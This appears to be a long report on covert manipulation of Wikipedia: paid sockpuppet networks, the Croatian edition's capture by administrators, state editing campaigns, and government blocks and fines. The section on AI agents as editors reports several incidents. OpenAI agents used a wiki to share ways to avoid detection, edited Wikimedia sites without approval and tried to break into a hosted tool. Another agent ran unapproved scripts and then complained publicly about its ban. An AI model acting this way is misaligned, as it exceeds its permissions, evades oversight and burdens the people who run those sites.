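Many customers got poor value because administrators deleted hundreds of the network's pages within days. One client discovered that its page was gone while trying to show it during a presentation. Wiki-PR blamed such deletions on the notability rule or on activist administrators. It is unclear how much of the company's work survived. A source close to the investigation told the Signpost that more than 12,000 articles might be involved, but that number matches the company's own boast about its clients and may be based on it.

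### How many accounts, and whose

Published counts of the accounts range from "more than 250" to 323. Sue Gardner, then the Foundation's executive director, gave the lower figure for accounts that volunteers had blocked or banned by October 21, 2013. Price (2013), *Wikimedia Foundation Executive Director Releases Response to Reports of Paid Advocacy Editing*, reproduces her statement in full. The volunteers' case file listed 323 confirmed sockpuppets and 84 more suspected ones. The two figures are compatible because Gardner's was a minimum. A month later the Foundation referred to more than 300 accounts under investigation, according to Price, *End It! Wikimedia Sends Cease and Desist Letter*.

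None of these figures is a reliable count of the accounts Wiki-PR controlled. The volunteers named the network after its oldest known account, Morning277, which had made more than 6,000 edits. They did not say who was behind the network, and the administrators Owens interviewed refused to speculate. Owens connected it to Wiki-PR by emailing a few dozen companies whose pages had disappeared. Four replied, and all had hired Wiki-PR.

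Then a paid editor named Mike Wood told the International Business Times that the Morning277 account was his. He said that he had no relationship with Wiki-PR and had made most of the account's edits without pay. He admitted using several accounts to create articles, and Wikipedia had blocked him for it. He said the confusion arose because a company unhappy with Wiki-PR might hire him next, or the reverse, and both would then have edited the same article.

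Wood had a reason to distance himself from the scandal, but the dates support part of his story. Morning277 had been active since November 2008, before Wiki-PR existed. He also identified a real flaw in tracing accounts through the articles they share, since two unconnected suppliers with a common customer can look like one network. The clients' testimony is still good evidence that Wiki-PR secretly edited for pay, but it can't establish which of the 323 accounts belonged to the company.

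### The ban, the lawyers' letter and the disclosure rule

On October 25, 2013, Wikipedia's volunteers banned Wiki-PR. The ban, as quoted by The Daily Dot, covered anyone who profited from editing the English Wikipedia on behalf of the company "or its founders". To have the ban lifted, according to *Foundation to Wiki-PR* (The ed17 and Tony1, 2013), Wiki-PR would have to name every sockpuppet and meatpuppet account it had used, list every article it had edited for money, and promise to work only through disclosed accounts.

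The company assured the Foundation that it would comply but kept looking for clients. On November 19 the Foundation's lawyers sent a letter demanding that the company stop editing until it met the volunteers' conditions. They wrote that the Foundation was prepared to take "any necessary legal action", as Today's General Counsel's *Wikipedia Threatens Lawsuit Against PR Firm That Edits* (2013) reports. French told journalists that Wiki-PR was working with the Foundation to resolve the matter. The Foundation denied that it was negotiating and told the company to take its case to the volunteers.

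French said the company did "paid editing and not paid advocacy". By his account, it advised clients on Wikipedia's rules and paid hundreds of other editors, who were real people rather than sockpuppets. He conceded some "bad calls" about which clients were notable. If Wood or other freelancers ran many of the confirmed sockpuppets, French's denial is easier to believe. But it answers only the charge of sockpuppetry, and a real person who takes a client's money and poses as a disinterested volunteer still deceives the other editors.

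In June 2014 the Foundation changed its terms of use to require anyone who edits for pay to disclose who is paying. Wikipedia's guidelines also strongly discourage paid editors from editing articles directly and ask them to propose changes on the talk page. The disclosure rule made enforcement simpler because concealing payment was now a violation in itself, and volunteers no longer had to show that an edit was biased or that one person ran several accounts. Several large public relations firms promised that year to follow Wikipedia's rules.

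Some firms kept editing in secret. In 2015, volunteers on the English Wikipedia uncovered 381 sockpuppets in a scheme they called Orangemoody, whose operators extorted money from businesses after reviewers had rejected draft articles about them. The Signpost's *News and notes* (2020) describes how French Wikipedians posed as customers to catch paid-editing firms and shut down more than 200 accounts. Posing as a customer or emailing former clients, as Owens did, can reveal who sold the edits, which CheckUser cannot.

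French and Fisher had started another firm, Status Labs, in 2012. Former employees told the Wall Street Journal in 2019 that the firm had continued to edit clients' articles after the ban. The ban named the founders as well as the company, so it would still have applied to work done under a new firm name. Wiki-PR's website was still online in October 2026.

### Portland's subcontractors

Portland Communications worked for governments and large philanthropies that already had Wikipedia articles and disliked parts of them, while Wiki-PR's customers included many small companies that wanted an article. Wikipedians had caught Portland editing for clients in-house years earlier, and it then passed the work to subcontractors. Claire Wilmot, a reporter for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom, interviewed former Portland employees during an eighteen-month investigation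 and published the results in January 2026.

Wilmot traced one subcontractor, Web3 Consulting, to a network of 26 sockpuppets. Wikipedia's administrators began blocking the accounts in 2020 and had blocked the whole network by 2024. Subcontracting put two businesses between the client and the account that made the edit, so a volunteer who identified a sockpuppet would learn little about who had ordered the edit.

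The clearest example concerns AGRA, formerly the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa, a Nairobi-based organisation with funding from the Gates Foundation that promotes commercial seeds and fertilisers. Its goals for 2020 were to double yields and incomes for 30 million small farming households and to halve food insecurity. That year Timothy Wise, a researcher at Tufts University, published an assessment that found AGRA was failing to meet them. AGRA removed the goals from its website around the same time.

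In The Elephant (2026), Wise describes the edits to AGRA's Wikipedia page. He has a stake in the matter because one of the edits removed his study, but the Wikipedia page's public history shows the changes.

An account called "Abelina Müller" removed the "Goals" section and moved its material into a new one, misspelled "Stretegy". The new text gave the deadline as 2021 instead of 2020, which made it look as though AGRA still had time. The edits also replaced the original goals with less ambitious ones. Another account, "Sw33t3stCl3mentin3", replaced the whole "Evaluation" section, which cited Wise's figures, with a list of AGRA's own publications. The deleted criticism included work by the Alliance for Food Sovereignty in Africa, a coalition opposed to AGRA's approach, and by the Oakland Institute, a US think tank.

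Wilmot called the removal of this well-sourced material among the most egregious examples she had seen from the network. U.S. Right to Know's *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism* dates the network's edits to 2020 and 2021. The group campaigns against industrial agriculture and has published Wise's work, so it is not a neutral observer either. Blocking the accounts in 2024 stopped the editor but did not restore the missing research. Volunteers restored it after Wilmot's story appeared, at least four years after the network had removed it.

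For Qatar, the same network edited articles about the construction boom before the 2022 World Cup and a terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. The Elephant says the editors removed mentions of human rights abuses, whereas the Bureau itself says they were "burying references to critical reporting". Editors can bury criticism simply by adding favourable material until the criticism sits far down the page. The network also promoted one side in the power struggle in Libya after Muammar Gaddafi's fall.

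### Why some edits last for years

In July 2021 somebody without an account deleted a long "Critiques" section from the same AGRA article and added a defence of the organisation's policy on genetically modified crops. Other editors reverted it the same day. Wilmot did not connect the edit to Web3 Consulting.

The usual explanation for the difference is the size of the edits. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital threats to civil society, quotes its researcher Alberto Fittarelli in *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026). He argues that "small Wikipedia edits punch above their weight" because readers hardly notice them. A patroller checking hundreds of changes is more likely to notice a missing page of text than a changed date. After a few later edits, the change is further down the page's history, and someone has to look for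 it to find it.

That explains how the deadline could change unnoticed, but deleting the "Evaluation" section was a larger change. It probably escaped notice partly because it was disguised. The editor had a registered account, and replacing one section with another can look like tidying up, whereas an unregistered editor who deletes criticism and adds praise is an obvious suspect. Neglect probably helped too, since an article that few people maintain can omit an important evaluation without any sabotage. Wikipedia's own quality ratings put the article near the bottom, and it also didn't mention that in 2022 the consulting firm Mathematica found that AGRA had missed its goal of raising incomes and food security for 9 million smallholders.

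The longer an edit survives, the greater the attacker's return. The earlier cost-and-benefit model used a single number for people reached, which for an encyclopedia is roughly readers per day multiplied by days online. If an article has 200 readers a day, an edit that volunteers revert the same day reaches at most 200 people, while one that lasts four years reaches about 290,000. A long-lived edit is also much more likely to be in place when an AI company copies Wikipedia for training.

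AGRA confirmed that it hired Portland, but said it knew nothing of Web3 Consulting and that its own communications team was meant to handle any authorised updates. The Gates Foundation, which had also used Portland, told Wise that it "was not involved in any effort to edit Wikipedia pages related to AGRA." Wilmot found no significant edits by the network on the pages of Bill Gates or the foundation. Every edit is on public record, but it remains unclear which client, if either, wanted the AGRA article changed.

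Wilmot's article reported that "it is hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia." In March 2026 an account on X nevertheless cited the reporters' investigation as proof that the site was "corrupt to its core", and Elon Musk, who owns both X and the rival encyclopedia Grokipedia, reposted the message with approval. The Bureau called this a complete distortion and repeated the sentence from Wilmot's article.

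Wilmot's sentence is consistent with what happened to AGRA's page, where most of the damage came from leaving things out. An editor who adds a false claim has to cite a source that other editors can check, but deleting a true claim requires no source, and readers who see only the current version have no sign that anything is missing. Wilmot followed only one network and thought there were probably many others. Her work shows that a determined client can get results on a page few editors watch, but it provides little evidence of how often clients succeed.

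### What the clients were paying for

Almost all of this happened before chatbots had a large audience. Wiki-PR's known activity ended nine years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the AGRA edits date from 2020 and 2021. These cases are strong evidence that authorities attract manipulation, but they cannot show that authorities attract more of it when AI systems rely on them.

Demand for paid editing may rise when other automated systems rely on Wikipedia. Wiki-PR's home page told customers to "claim your top spot in Google search results", because Google tended to rank Wikipedia articles first, so clients were paying partly for a high Google ranking. The quoted price of an article rose at least fourfold between 2011 and 2013, although larger clients or better salesmanship may explain the increase as much as Google does. Chatbots give such clients another reason to pay,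 and Wilmot now cites AI training as a reason to protect Wikipedia. It is not yet clear whether clients have responded.

No one has traced the network's changes into a chatbot's answers either. The AGRA article would be an unusually good place to try, because its slanted version was online while companies were collecting training data for several generations of models, and volunteers have since restored the missing research. A researcher could ask models trained before and after the repair when AGRA was due to meet its goals and what independent evaluators had found. An answer that gave the altered deadline would be imperfect evidence of the edits' influence, since a model could also have learned the later date from AGRA's own publications.

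### AI agents as editors

Cheap software may change the economics of paid editing more than chatbots' reliance on Wikipedia does. Wiki-PR's defenders were caught because they repeated one another's arguments, and a language model can give each sockpuppet its own style and a plausible record of harmless edits. CheckUser would still catch accounts that share a computer and a connection, but the volunteers' other methods depend on human carelessness, which automation can reduce. Volunteers could also use language models to search neglected articles for old deletions of well-sourced criticism, which would have found the missing AGRA section.

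The incidents on record so far look rather different from paid editing. In September 2026 Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had taken over a German wiki. TechSpot points out that this was DseWiki, an obscure site about programming, though some accounts called it the German Wikipedia. The agents used it for around six weeks as a message board for sharing answers and ways to avoid detection, and outside researchers later reconstructed about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026).

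The Wikimedia Foundation then searched its own sites and announced on October 5 that it had found activity by agents it believes OpenAI operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the statement at length. The agents had edited Wikimedia wikis without seeking the approval Wikipedia requires for bots. Almost all the edits were tests in "sandboxes", or practice areas, and none appeared on pages general readers see. In a few edits, the agents changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently so they could use it to fetch data from other websites. Agents also tried and failed to break into a note-taking tool hosted by the Foundation, but it found no sign that they had compromised its systems or used them to coordinate. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems* reports that OpenAI said it was working with the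 Foundation to review the activity.

These agents seem to have been seeking Wikimedia's tools and data, and there is no evidence that they tried to slant an article. But they used resources that the Foundation needs for other work. They made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata, its database of facts, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The Foundation also complained about the effort of working out whose agents they were. Several technology companies have agreements with the Foundation for more orderly access to its data, but Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* notes that OpenAI is not among them.

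An AI agent called TomWikiAssist edited Wikipedia directly. Volunteers blocked it indefinitely in 2026 for running unapproved scripts and editing at scale, and some tried to halt it with a "killswitch" for Anthropic's Claude models. The agent then published complaints about its treatment. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, called the ban an overreaction but admitted that he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience, according to Gizmodo. As with Morning277, other editors could learn little from the account's name about who was responsible for its actions.

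The English Wikipedia now prohibits AI-generated articles. Like the 2014 disclosure rule, the prohibition lets volunteers act without first proving that a text is false or that somebody paid for it, but they still have to recognise that a machine wrote it. They have compiled a guide to a few dozen signs of machine writing, such as stock phrases and formatting habits. The Signpost's *In the media* (2026) points out that anyone can give the same guide to a language model and tell it to avoid everything on the list.

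## The takeover of Croatian Wikipedia

From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of volunteer administrators controlled the Croatian-language Wikipedia and rewrote the history of the Second World War and the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s to suit the Croatian far right. Unlike Wiki-PR and Portland's subcontractors, who had to hide their edits from the volunteers who ran Wikipedia, these administrators ran the edition themselves. The Wikimedia Foundation hired an outside expert to examine the case and in June 2021 published the expert's assessment, which called it "project capture". The group appeared to consist of real-life friends, ideological sympathisers and political allies.

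### What an administrator can do

Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, and each largely governs itself. Its editors write their own policies and choose their own administrators, who can block accounts, delete pages and lock articles against editing. Two rarer roles are meant to keep administrators honest: bureaucrats, who can appoint and dismiss them, and checkusers, who run technical checks for sockpuppets (multiple accounts secretly run by one person).

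On the Croatian edition, members of one group came to hold these posts too. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2024) reconstructs how this happened from interviews with Wikipedians. For a time, one administrator was practically the only active bureaucrat. Another built up what one interviewee, a steward (an elected volunteer with powers across all editions), called a "personality cult" and installed friendly administrators and two checkusers. According to the steward, one of those checkusers later fabricated data to clear the administrator during an abuse investigation. The group settled its positions in private chats on Discord and Telegram, then presented them on the site as agreed.

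The edition had no written policy on blocking, so administrators could block critics more or less as they liked. One administrator blocked an editor for pointing out the site's far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech. A former editor who wrote on LGBT subjects said administrators watched for edits on those subjects and repeatedly deleted them over technicalities of language and style. Another compared the administrators to "medieval lords" and everyone else to serfs.

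Sockpuppets protected the group from being voted out. Kubura, the administrator who led it, used about eighty of them to sway discussions and elections. In 2014 only around 150 people made more than five edits a month on the Croatian edition, so a fraction of the sockpuppets could have decided a close vote. Each election the group won this way gave it more power to block people who might have voted against it.

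### How the group lost control

Editors began complaining around 2007. In September 2013 a Facebook page started exposing the worst articles, a national newspaper put the story on its front page, and Croatia's education minister told students to use other sources, such as the English Wikipedia. That year volunteers opened a "request for comment", a public discussion on a site shared by all Wikipedia editions. The administrators stayed in charge for another seven years.

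In November 2020 another request for comment ended in a global ban on Kubura, which shut him out of every Wikimedia project. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* attributes the ban to the Foundation, but *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), a report for the Signpost, shows that it came from the volunteers' discussion. Other members of the group lost their administrator rights in March 2021. Editors elected new administrators, people who had left in disgust came back, and they began rewriting the articles. The assessment warned that the banned administrators might return under new names and try again.

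The Foundation's head of trust and safety, Jan Eissfeldt, told Smallbones that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks". The damage lasted beyond the ban. In 2022 one of the new administrators told Kharazian and colleagues that fighting vandalism took up much of their time and left less for writing the rules the edition still lacked.

### Where denial began

Jasenovac was a concentration camp run by the Ustasha, the Croatian fascist movement that governed a Nazi puppet state from 1941 to 1945. The English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedias all called it a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp". It also gave known deniers' much lower death tolls the same weight as professional historians' estimates.

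Prisoners at Jasenovac did perform forced labour, so the label was partly true. The Zagreb historian Hrvoje Klasić called it misleading because it left out the rest, and said it repeated the language of Ustasha propaganda. The death toll is harder to handle because people have both inflated and minimised it. Historians have compiled lists naming between 84,000 and 89,000 people killed at the camp. The evidence does not support the figure of 700,000 that socialist Yugoslavia promoted and officials in Serbia still repeat. A chatbot that treated every downward revision as denial would therefore defend a false number, while one that gave "both sides" equal space would reproduce the Croatian article.

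Some other articles contained falsehoods, such as a claim listed in The Record that Hitler attacked Poland because Poles had committed genocide against Germans. The Record also lists attempts to add "neutral" views to articles on Ustasha leaders involved in mass killings. Administrators invoked neutrality, one of Wikipedia's founding principles, to soften accounts of well-documented crimes, much as the users in Kryshtal's tests asked chatbots for balance on Srebrenica.

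The assessment also found flattering articles on men whom the Yugoslavia tribunal had convicted of war crimes. Al Jazeera's *Are Croat nationalists pushing a political agenda on Wikipedia?* names two of them, the Bosnian Croat general Slobodan Praljak and Ratko Mladić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb army at the time of the Srebrenica massacre. The Wikipedia articles gave the charges without proper context, and some left charges out. The same problem appeared in the Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions, which complicates any claim that the other editions resisted.

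### Why the researchers compared four editions

Speakers of Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian can understand one another, but Wikipedia has a separate edition for each language, as well as an older "Serbo-Croatian" edition meant for everyone. The assessment partly blamed this arrangement because it let editors sort themselves by nationality and political outlook, so each edition lost the people most likely to object to its biases. The assessment recommended that the editions choose their administrators jointly and consider merging.

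Kharazian and colleagues thought this explanation was incomplete, because the same split had produced the Serbian and Bosnian editions, but only the Croatian edition's government was completely taken over. The four communities used the same software, wrote in nearly the same language and argued over the same wars, so the researchers looked for the cause in how each one ran itself.

The researchers interviewed 15 people between April and October 2022, all but one by video. Five mainly edited the Croatian edition, four the Serbian and one the English, and the other five worked across editions or for the Foundation. They coded the transcripts line by line, grouped the codes into themes and arrived at three features that they think combined to make capture possible.

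One is the edition's value to someone who wants to spread a nationalist account of history. The figures below, which the researchers took from Wikipedia's statistics, are monthly averages since 2016 for editors and devices.

| Edition | Articles | Active editors | Readers' devices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million |
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million |
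| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million |

The Serbo-Croatian edition had few readers for its size, since Google favours the national editions and hardly anyone calls their own language Serbo-Croatian. One interviewee described it as a place for "outcasts" from the other editions. A nationalist group had less to gain from taking over the Serbo-Croatian or Bosnian edition than the Croatian one, but the Serbian edition was as attractive a target as the Croatian.

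The researchers argue that the Serbian edition was protected partly by its *bureaucratic openness*, meaning that newcomers could easily reach positions of power. One of its founders recalled making people administrators after a month of editing and bureaucrats after two. This put many people with different politics in charge before anyone had organised a takeover, although a hostile group could have joined just as easily. One editor estimated the split between liberals and right-wingers at about half and half. On the Croatian edition, the founders drifted away between 2005 and 2007, and their successors promoted people they knew.

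The remaining feature is *formal organisation*. The Serbian edition had written rules for removing administrators, and voters needed recent edits and an account at least three months old, which made sockpuppets harder to use. Its blocking policy said that blocks were meant to prevent damage, not to punish. Serbia also had an active Wikimedia chapter, a registered nonprofit that supports the local community. Chapters seldom interfere with articles, but a legal organisation that runs public events draws attention from Wikimedians elsewhere, who are then more likely to notice a takeover.

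The researchers combine the three features into a model of risk. For an edition worth capturing, the risk is highest when its leadership is closed and relies on personal ties instead of formal rules. The risk is moderate if the edition has either open leadership or formal rules, and low if it has both.

### What four cases can establish

Only the Serbian and Croatian editions were valuable targets, so the case for openness and formal rules depends on comparing those two. The Serbian edition had both protections and the Croatian had neither, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. Among other differences, the Serbian edition had more potential editors, because Serbian has about 7.3 million native speakers and Croatian 4.9 million.

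Cause and effect are also hard to separate. In June 2021 the Croatian page on administrators still described no way to remove one. A group determined to stay in power was unlikely to write such a procedure, so the missing rules could be either a cause or a result of the takeover. The small number of editors could also be either, since several interviewees said people left because of the hostile atmosphere.

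The interviewees mostly came from one side, and two former Croatian administrators who were said to have played key roles did not reply to the researchers. A founder of the Serbian edition supplied much of the testimony about its early openness and some of the criticism of the Croatian edition. None of the interviewees worked mainly on the Bosnian or Serbo-Croatian editions. The researchers did not speak the language fluently, so they interviewed people in English and used machine translation to check what they heard against the editions' discussion pages.

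The other editions may have been captured too. In 2021 a group of Bosnian academics told Al Jazeera that administrators of the Bosnian edition had deleted their additions, sometimes within seconds, and banned three of their five accounts. Part of the dispute was over whether to describe people as Bosnian or as Bosniak, Serb or Croat, and the academics had their own political position on that question.

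The Serbian edition has had a more serious crisis. On March 30, 2026, the Foundation globally banned at least six of its editors, some of them administrators. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) reports that three more administrators then resigned. Serbian magazines had accused the edition of nationalist revisionism in 2024 and of pro-government framing in 2025, but the Foundation gave no public reasons for the bans. An experienced Serbian editor said that the six included supporters and opponents of the government and did not seem to have acted together. If they acted separately, this was not a capture like the Croatian one, and the edition's openness may have helped prevent one, as the study suggests. Openness evidently did not keep the articles free of bias. The study's model predicts who will control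 an edition, but loosely governed editors who share a national outlook can slant an article without any group taking over.

### Why outsiders missed it

A captured encyclopedia keeps its name, logo, published principles and reputation. In 2019, a guideline telling an AI model to trust Wikipedia would have covered the Croatian edition as well as the English one. Wiki-PR's accounts broke the site's rules, so volunteers could find them by looking for rule-breakers. But on the Croatian edition, some of the editors with long records of reverted edits and blocks had tried to correct the articles. According to Cyber Security News, the assessment noted that research on organised disinformation in Wikipedia had focused on how often people edit and on filtering out suspicious editors. Neither method would have worked well against administrators.

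Sampling articles would not have helped much either. The assessment described profound distortion in "hundreds of articles", but the edition had more than 200,000. If 500 of 200,000 were badly distorted, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them 78% of the time. In 2011 Kubelka and Šoštarić had 24 experts compare 250 pairs of articles from Croatian Wikipedia and the national encyclopedia, and the experts judged 91% of the Wikipedia articles neutral. Even a test aimed at genocide denial could have missed the problem. An earlier comparison that Kharazian and colleagues cite found that the Croatian edition described Srebrenica as genocide, but Croatian nationalists had no reason to play down a crime by Bosnian Serb forces.

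Many Croatians knew about the bias by 2013. Outsiders had trouble judging whether they were right, because people who lose arguments on an honest Wikipedia also complain that a clique has taken it over. Judging such a complaint requires someone who reads the language and knows the history, and the Foundation did not commission such a person until 2021. Comparing language editions would have been much easier and would have caught the Jasenovac article, whose description of the camp differed from the one in four larger editions.

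### Language models and small Wikipedias

Nobody who investigated the takeover measured its effect on language models. Models were certainly trained on the edition while the group controlled it. For example, Google's multilingual BERT, released in 2018, was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, including Croatian. But a model trained on an article won't necessarily repeat its claims.

The effect on models could be large because the less text exists in a language, the larger Wikipedia's share of it tends to be, and the fewer other accounts a model has to learn from. It could also be small, because a model trained on Croatian text will also have been trained on the Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions, whose wording is close enough to compete directly, and on far more material in English. Wikipedia's page histories preserve both the 2019 edition and the repaired one, so a researcher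 could train a model on each and ask both in Croatian what kind of camp Jasenovac was. Asking again in English would show whether the slant carries over into that language.

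## State campaigns against Wikipedia

A government that dislikes what Wikipedia publishes can send people to edit the articles, fine the Wikimedia Foundation, block the site, or publish an altered copy of the whole encyclopedia. Fines, blocks and copies are public, so it is usually clear who is responsible. But edits are nearly anonymous, and researchers who have looked for state editors have mostly been unable to say whether they found any.

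### Blocked accounts on the Ukraine war article

*Information Warfare and Wikipedia* (Miller, Smith and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to study such campaigns. It was published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group on extremism and disinformation, with the firm CASM Technology. The study started from the English article on the Russo-Ukrainian war, created in 2014. By March 1, 2022, 1,766 users had made 7,905 edits to the article. Wikipedia had blocked 89 of those users, and excluding three malfunctioning bots left 86 accounts to study. It had blocked 41 of them for suspected sockpuppetry or after a CheckUser investigation, and others for vandalism, abusing other editors or repeatedly adding claims without sources.

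The 86 accounts had made 681 edits to the article, or 8.6% of the total. Analysts checked every website these edits linked to against published lists of state-sponsored and state-affiliated media, and examined the site itself if it was on neither list. Only 22 edits added a link to state-sponsored or state-affiliated media. The analysts judged 16 of these contentious because they fitted Russian government narratives. Some made pro-Western accounts sound less certain and pro-Kremlin accounts more certain, while others inserted Kremlin statements or a version of the region's history that favoured Russia.

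Sixteen edits in eight years is a small number, and even these may have had nothing to do with the Russian state. The list of 37 websites included Ukraine's state news agency and The Blaze, a conservative American outlet. The researchers did not compare the blocked accounts with unblocked ones, so it is impossible to tell whether 22 such edits out of 681 is unusual.

A wider search of everything the 86 accounts had edited found 2,421 edits that added state-affiliated links, out of nearly 795,000. The page with the most of these edits was a list of traffic accidents. The pages on the 2021 Formula One season and the actress Fan Bingbing also ranked high, which suggests that many of these editors were citing a Russian or Chinese news site for ordinary facts.

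The method was more useful for generating leads. The researchers mapped which editors had added the same links and found an unregistered user, still unblocked, whose edit matched a known sockpuppet's almost word for word. They say such patterns do not establish coordination or strategic intent. Because they started from accounts that Wikipedia had already caught, they could not tell how many others had gone undetected.

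### State editors and patriotic volunteers

Between October 2023 and January 2024, Kurek, Budak and Gilbert interviewed 13 experienced editors of the English Wikipedia's articles on the Russia-Ukraine war for *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024). All agreed that both pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian accounts had been disruptive, but none had seen clear evidence of a state operation. Most thought the pro-Russian editors were probably private citizens with nationalist views who got their news from Russian state media.

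Two of the interviewees did suspect editors they had met elsewhere of working for a state. One was convinced that Azerbaijan had organised editing about Nagorno-Karabakh, the territory it disputed with Armenia. Accounts copied wording from government press releases and uploaded high-quality photographs of Azerbaijan's president that presumably only an official photographer could have taken. Someone had recruited editors on Facebook, and the supply of people who did not mind being blocked seemed endless.

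The other described pro-Russian accounts active between 2014 and 2016. They edited only during working hours, wrote poor English and made the same change in article after article, such as moving Donetsk from Ukraine to Russia. They never argued for their edits or appealed against a block, and another account would take over. Pro-Ukrainian editors in the same years protested loudly when administrators blocked them, as people do when they care about a subject.

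Many people sincerely hold the views their government promotes, so a slanted edit is very weak evidence that the government ordered it. Indifference to being blocked is better evidence, because a volunteer, unlike an employee, would lose a reputation built over years. But it only suggests that someone paid for the edits, not who. Qatar's edits, for example, reached Wikipedia through a London public relations firm and its subcontractor. The photographs are stronger evidence because they point to someone with access to the president's office. To prove that a government directed the edits, an investigator would need something like a contract, a payment record, leaked instructions or a government office's network address, though even an address can be faked.

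Governments can also prompt volunteers to act without employing them. In October 2022 Wikipedia's editors deleted a three-sentence article about a war monument in occupied Donetsk. The article had no citations and claimed that Ukraine's army had killed more than 500 children. Somebody recreated it in November. In December, Russia's ambassador told the UN Security Council that the deletion showed the West was hiding the truth about the war. Unregistered users then crowded onto the article's talk page to complain. The ambassador's speech seems to have sent them there, though they may all have been acting on their own initiative.

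The lack of evidence of a Russian operation after 2022 has several possible explanations. Russia may have preferred Telegram and TikTok, where other researchers and journalists have documented its campaigns. Wikipedia's defences may also have discouraged an attempt. Within 12 hours of the invasion article's creation, administrators had restricted editing to accounts at least 30 days old with more than 500 edits, and editors had already ruled out most Russian state media as sources. Alternatively, state editors may have been active without anyone recognising them. The interviewees found that experienced editors who knew the rules did more damage than newcomers, and a competent state operation would use editors like that. One interviewee also estimated that hundreds of thousands of articles in this subject area are on nobody's watchlist, so changes to them could easily go unnoticed.

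Suspicion has spread to other countries on weaker evidence. One of Miller and colleagues' interviewees believed Russia might be coordinating edits aimed at Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as well as Ukraine. The interviewee also thought paid pro-Russian editors had added a time-zone map showing Crimea as part of Russia, but a private nationalist could equally have done so.

The best-documented case of suspected state infiltration involves China. In September 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation banned seven editors linked to a group in mainland China and removed administrator powers from twelve more users. It said the group had sought elected positions and access to personal information about other editors. Miller and colleagues call this the clearest sign of a concerted state attempt to change Wikipedia. However, the Foundation referred to people promoting "the aims of China", which could also describe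 patriotic volunteers.

Whether a state runs a sockpuppet account makes little difference to the daily work of protecting a Wikipedia article. Editors block an account once they know it is a sockpuppet, and several of Kurek and colleagues' interviewees said they did not need to know more. State involvement matters a great deal for predicting the next attempt, however, because a state can replace blocked accounts for as long as it is willing to pay.

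### Turkey blocks the whole site

On April 29, 2017, Turkey blocked Wikipedia in every language over two articles, "State-Sponsored Terrorism" and "Foreign involvement in the Syrian Civil War". *Turkish Constitutional Court's Wikipedia decision* (Gültekin Várkonyi, 2020) explains that the national police authority complained that the articles relied on unverified sources, made political claims without evidence and used offensive language about Turkey. The telecommunications regulator gave the Wikimedia Foundation 14 hours to remove the articles. It then blocked the entire site because, according to the Turkish Constitutional Court's summary, blocking individual pages was not technically possible. Wikipedia encrypts its connections, so a network operator can see that somebody is visiting the site but not which article they are reading.

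The Foundation sued, and in December 2019 Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled ten to six that the block violated freedom of expression, partly because it had no end date. Turkey restored access on January 15, 2020, when the ruling was officially published, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Wikipedia ban lifted after top court ruling issued*. The European Court of Human Rights declared the Foundation's separate case inadmissible in 2022, according to Strasbourg Observers' *The Calm Before the Storm?* (2022).

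The two articles changed during the dispute. The Foundation told the court that volunteers had revised them extensively and that the block was therefore no longer justified, and the court noted that the newer text was more objective. Volunteers may have improved the articles because the block drew attention to them, or softened passages in the hope of getting it lifted. The Foundation did not delete the articles, but the case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a threat has influenced an encyclopedia.

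### Russia's fines and the threat behind them

Russia has so far left Wikipedia accessible and fined its owner instead. In April 2022, a court fined the Foundation for refusing to delete articles on the killings in Bucha, the destruction of medical facilities in Mariupol and the manufacture of gunpowder, according to 72news.ru's *Суд Москвы оштрафовал компанию-владельца «Википедии» на 3,5 млн рублей*. That article and Lenta.ru's *Владельца «Википедии» оштрафовали в России* (2026) list several later fines, and the courts imposed two much larger ones in November 2026.

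| Date | Fine in roubles | Material at issue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2023 | 2 million | Locations of Russian military units |
| June 2025 | 3 million | "LGBT propaganda" |
| July 2025 | 3.5 million | Prohibited information |
| April 2026 | 3.5 million | Prohibited information, not specified |
| November 10, 2026 | 15.2 million | Prohibited information, on four counts |
| November 30, 2026 | 10.8 million | Drug-making instructions, suicide methods, "LGBT propaganda" |

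The last fine was about $130,000, according to TASS's *Moscow court fines Wikipedia owner $130,000 for failing to remove prohibited content*, and most of it was a penalty for repeated refusal. At the same exchange rate, the two November fines total about $310,000, which is more than twice the other four combined but small for a foundation that raises well over $100 million a year.

Between the two, on November 19, Russia's Prosecutor General accused the Foundation of a deliberate information campaign to destabilise the country and warned that it could be declared "undesirable" if it continued, as Vedomosti's *Владельца «Википедии» оштрафовали на 10,8 млн рублей* (2026) reports. This threat was more serious than a fine, which the Foundation can ignore from its offices in San Francisco, because people who take part in an undesirable organisation's work can be prosecuted under Russian law. A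 volunteer in Moscow would have to consider whether editing an article might count as taking part.

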